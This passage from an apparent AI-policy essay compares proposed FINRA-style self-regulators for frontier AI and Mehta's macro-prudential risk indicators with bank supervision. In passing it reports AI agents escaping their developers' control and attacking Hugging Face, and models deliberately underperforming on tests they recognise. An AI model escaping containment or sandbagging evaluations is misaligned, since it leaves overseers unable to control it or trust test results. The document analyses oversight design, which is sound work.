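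A spending threshold would still miss a small company that caught up while spending little. Companies could also dispute which research counts, because the sample definition depends partly on whether the work aims at abilities comparable to human thinking. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately don't specify what the companies would have to do. Their threshold would work well with the powers Wills proposes, since a supervisor would already know a company before it trained its next model.

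### How FINRA regulates securities brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Mark Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms because a brokerage must join to trade securities. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

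FINRA can make minor rule changes immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes need the SEC's approval after public comment, which often takes a few months. FINRA also examines its members and can fine, suspend or permanently ban them. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Thomas wants a similar body for AI because a company that spends longer on testing releases its model later and loses customers to less careful rivals. If every developer had to follow the same rules, none would lose out by obeying them. A statute could also protect companies from antitrust lawsuits when they agreed on safety standards.

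A financial-style supervisor can come under too much influence from the industry it oversees. In 1996 the SEC found that this had happened to FINRA's predecessor, which had failed to police the Nasdaq stock market properly and was too heavily influenced by Nasdaq dealers. The SEC ordered it to bring in more people from outside the industry. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that on 2 November FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives outnumber public ones on its board by one or two seats. FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest disappeared when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that staff, not the board, decide whom to punish.

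### Designs for an AI version of FINRA

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, July 2026) worked out the details that other proposals had mostly left open. Any American company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the proposed body. The supervising agency would update this threshold, because existing members might otherwise set it to suit themselves.

| Part | Thomas's design | Purpose |
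|---|---|---|
| Board | Independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. Members elect the industry governors. A new independent governor needs a majority of both groups. | Stops one company, or the industry as a whole, from controlling the board |
| Rulemaking | Staff draft the rules and the agency approves them. The agency can request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response is inadequate. | Stops the SRO from writing one set of rules and then doing nothing |
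| Examination | Staff check training, testing and monitoring. Models must pass safety tests before anyone uses them, even inside the company. | Covers models that the public never sees |
| Funding | Providers of computing power pay a levy, and the law sets upper and lower limits. | Stops any one developer from threatening the budget |
| Appeals | A company can appeal to the SRO's board, then to the agency, then to a federal court. | Gives public officials and judges the last word |

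In April, Thomas proposed giving every member company a seat on the board. By July he feared that this would make the board too large and give individual firms too much influence, although he would accept it for a transitional period.

He would build the supervising agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the government. He argues that an SRO would be more independent than an ordinary agency, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but could not dismiss the SRO's board. This protection is only partial, because the agency would have to approve every rule, so a president who disliked the SRO could still block its work.

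Three other versions appeared in June and July:

- Google called its version a "FARO". It would cover foreign models as well as American ones. In the long run, Google wants each country to test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals.
- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants independent technical experts to review models. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the industry would pay for the staff and computing power, and the body would develop tests for cyber and biological threats with government agencies and national laboratories.
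- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a body that would answer to the SEC. Yang (2026), who summarised Bloomberg's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the finance and technology industries would both help set the standards, but that it was unclear which tests the body would run.

Thomas disagrees with parts of these plans. The SEC has long experience of supervising SROs but lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge cyber or biological tests. Thomas also thinks that board members need political judgement and the ability to ask awkward questions more than they need scientific fame. None of the other plans explains who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen if one refused.

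### Objections to an AI version of FINRA

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's plan. Agreement among these rivals may mean the idea is practical, but it may also mean they expect to control the supervisor. FINRA has thousands of members, so it doesn't depend much on any single brokerage. An AI version would have perhaps a dozen members, including a few of the richest and most influential companies in the world.

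Thomas replies that a small membership is easier for the public and the agency to watch, and that each company will want the SRO to investigate its competitors. Rivalry would probably help catch a company that broke a rule the others obeyed, but it would help much less with practices that benefit all the members. If every company relied on AI agents to speed up its research, for example, none would have much reason to propose strict limits on them. The independent majority and the agency's power to write a rule itself are therefore essential to the design. FINRA's request to give up its own public majority shows that such protections may not last.

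The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a different objection in August 2026. It expects an AI version of FINRA to gradually become a government agency, as FINRA partly has. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said the stock exchanges should lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". The exchanges did not regulate themselves well enough, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change their rules.

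Constitutional law also requires public officials to keep the final say when Congress lets private bodies help regulate an industry. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found at an early stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI company barred by an SRO from releasing a model might make the same argument. Closer government control would answer it, but would also bring back the delays an SRO is supposed to avoid.

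Thomas's design avoids some of this difficulty. The SRO would mostly impose lighter measures, such as extra tests, and leave model suspensions and large fines to the agency. In an emergency, however, the response would depend on how fast the agency could act.

Cato would divide the work among several private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set minimum standards for all of them, and only government could impose penalties or block a model. This arrangement would be easier to defend in court, and competing evaluators might develop better tests.

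But some dangers do not fall within a single agency's remit. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were a cybersecurity problem, but they had also escaped their developer's control, and no existing department specialises in loss of control. If oversight were divided among several bodies, they would also have to compete for the few people who can do this work.

Other critics object to the industry writing its own rules. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026), a Roosevelt Institute piece, accepts a narrow role for SROs but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked that government, "not AI companies", set mandatory standards. Some conservatives object that SROs are unaccountable and hold powers that belong to government. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds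 odd* (2026) supports the proposal but notes that the newspaper had earlier published a case for abolishing SROs on those grounds.

### Where the idea stands in December 2026

The United States has not created a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI. The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order that called for one, but by late August the order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. A month later, Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord, which created no such body. There was no public sign by early December that the administration had revived the order.

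An order alone could not have done everything Thomas wants, because only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Thomas suggests that until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary body, and federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that ignore its standards.

Members of Congress have mostly proposed other approaches. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would require large developers to hire licensed private organisations to check whether they follow their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate. The organisations would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Each company would still write its own framework, whereas an SRO would set common rules. Roll Call's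 *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes another plan, which the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released in October.

### Watching for danger across the industry

An examiner who knows one company well can still miss a problem that several companies share. This happened in banking before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators have since added "macro-prudential" measures, which aim to protect the financial system as a whole. For example, they can make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast.

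*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar system for the models that AI companies use internally. Companies, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government office. The office would look for patterns and pass each report to a team of specialists with a response plan ready. The office would also use three scores to decide how strictly a company must control each model.

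**Effective Compute-at-Risk** estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong aims. The formula is *C* × *A* × *R*, where *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is how independently the model can act and *R* is how many people and systems it can affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is for the most independent or most widely used model in the industry.

**Cumulative Red-Team Hours** measures how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has deeper access.

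The Alignment Robustness Score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, for example during long tasks or when users try to trick it.

Mehta works through a hypothetical model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its estimated independence is 0.70 and its estimated reach is 0.15. Multiplying these by the operations gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the supervisor uses the highest plausible values, 0.85 for independence and 0.25 for reach. This raises the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, so the incomplete disclosure puts the model in the strictest tier.

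The same model has also had too little testing:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum for this tier is 1,000. The model also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75. The company would have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from changing production code until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools.

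These weights would give companies a useful incentive to open their systems to independent testers. To make up the missing 412 hours, the company could have its own team work another 1,373 hours, or give a fully independent tester complete access for 412. But the company could still pass without any more outside testing, so a supervisor might want a separate minimum for independent hours.

Two kinds of signal would cover the whole industry. A Capability Surge Index would track how fast the most important companies' combined Compute-at-Risk was growing, along with scores on standard tests and any crossing of a danger threshold. If the index rose sharply, the supervisor would have to decide publicly whether to tighten the rules for everyone. A separate alert would go off if, for example, the same trick defeated two companies' safeguards within one reporting period. In July 2026 Anthropic and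 Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's within days, the kind of pattern a central office might have noticed earlier.

Nobody has tested these indicators. Mehta's paper contains no experiments and describes its thresholds as illustrative. It proposes a pilot at one company, and exercises in which officials would respond to a simulated theft or a sudden jump in ability. Neither of the two American agencies Mehta suggests for the job has the power to require such reports.

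The formula also has weaknesses that a pilot should examine. Because *A* and *R* compare each model with the industry's leader, they would not change if every company's agents became more independent at the same pace. The surge index would then miss part of the industry-wide change it is meant to detect, unless the test scores revealed it. An isolated model also gets a very low score because its reach is close to zero, but OpenAI believed its agents were isolated until they broke out. Mehta would set a minimum value for the reach of powerful models, which helps only if the minimum is high enough.

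Mehta concedes that ratios and tiers could provide false assurance by making guesses look precise. METR's work at Anthropic shows this danger is real. METR had far better data about one company than a new government office would have about the whole industry, yet estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method.

### How well the comparison with banking holds

| Feature | Banks | Frontier AI companies | Does the financial practice transfer? |
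|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measures | Capital ratios have common definitions | No agreed measure of catastrophic risk | Fails for now; a low score cannot yet trigger automatic action |
| Number and similarity of firms | Thousands, many of them alike | A handful, with different systems | Dedicated teams transfer; statistical comparison with peers mostly fails |
| Speed of change | Credit risks usually build up over years, though a run can take a day | Abilities can change within weeks or months | Needs change; supervisors must watch continuously |
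| Reversibility of harm | Central banks can lend, and insurers can repay depositors | Nobody can recall stolen weights or undo a deadly attack | Rescue fails; checks must come before the dangerous step |
| Skilled staff | Agencies train examiners in established methods | Few experts, and companies pay them far more | Needs change in pay and hiring |
| Deposit insurance | The government carries part of the risk, so it has a reason to intrude | No comparable guarantee | Fails as a reason, but public safety can replace it |
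| Behaviour during tests | Loans do not react to an examiner | Models may recognise a test and behave differently | Needs change; test results need checking against everyday records |

The biggest weakness in the comparison with banking is that AI has no agreed measures of risk. American law lets regulators order a bank to raise capital when a ratio falls below a set level, because everyone calculates the ratio in much the same way. Even so, large banks have chosen favourable assumptions when using their own models to measure risk. International standards now limit the benefit of doing so. A bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital it needs, may not fall below 72.5% of the result from a standard formula. AI has no standard formula that could set such a floor, so for now a supervisor would have to rely on judgement and on simple facts,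 such as whether an agent had left its test environment.

The risk of irreversible harm is a reason for an AI supervisor to act earlier than a bank supervisor would. If a bank fails, the government can protect depositors and sell what remains, but no institution can do the same after an AI disaster. Wills's proposed power to delay a release and Thomas's proposed tests before internal use account for this difference better than the usual sequence in banking, which starts with a confidential finding and may take months to reach an order.

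Staffing is the best argument for an SRO. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and Congress is very unlikely to pay a civil servant that much. New York's AI office announced its first full-time employee only in September. Congress does give some regulators more freedom over funding and pay than Thomas suggests. The OCC is funded by fees from banks, and federal bank regulators set their own pay scales, although these are nowhere near $1 million. Wills hopes that the chance to make important decisions will attract some people for less pay. A public supervisor could also hire private evaluators for technical work and leave the decisions to its own officials.

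Banks accept examiners partly in exchange for deposit insurance, which makes deposits a cheap and fairly stable source of money. AI companies receive nothing similar, so they have less reason to accept such intrusion. But the government also supervises nuclear plants and aircraft makers, because their accidents can kill people who never agreed to the risk. The same reasoning applies to AI, and a legal ban on unsupervised training would give a supervisor the leverage that deposit insurance provides in banking.

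Bank supervision is only a limited guide to overseeing models that behave differently during tests. A bank's managers can make a stress test look better, as Silicon Valley Bank's did, but the loans do not change in response to being examined. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately did worse on tests they recognised. A supervisor who saw only test results could therefore underestimate a model's abilities or overestimate its safety. Access to internal records, which bank examiners already have, is a partial remedy.
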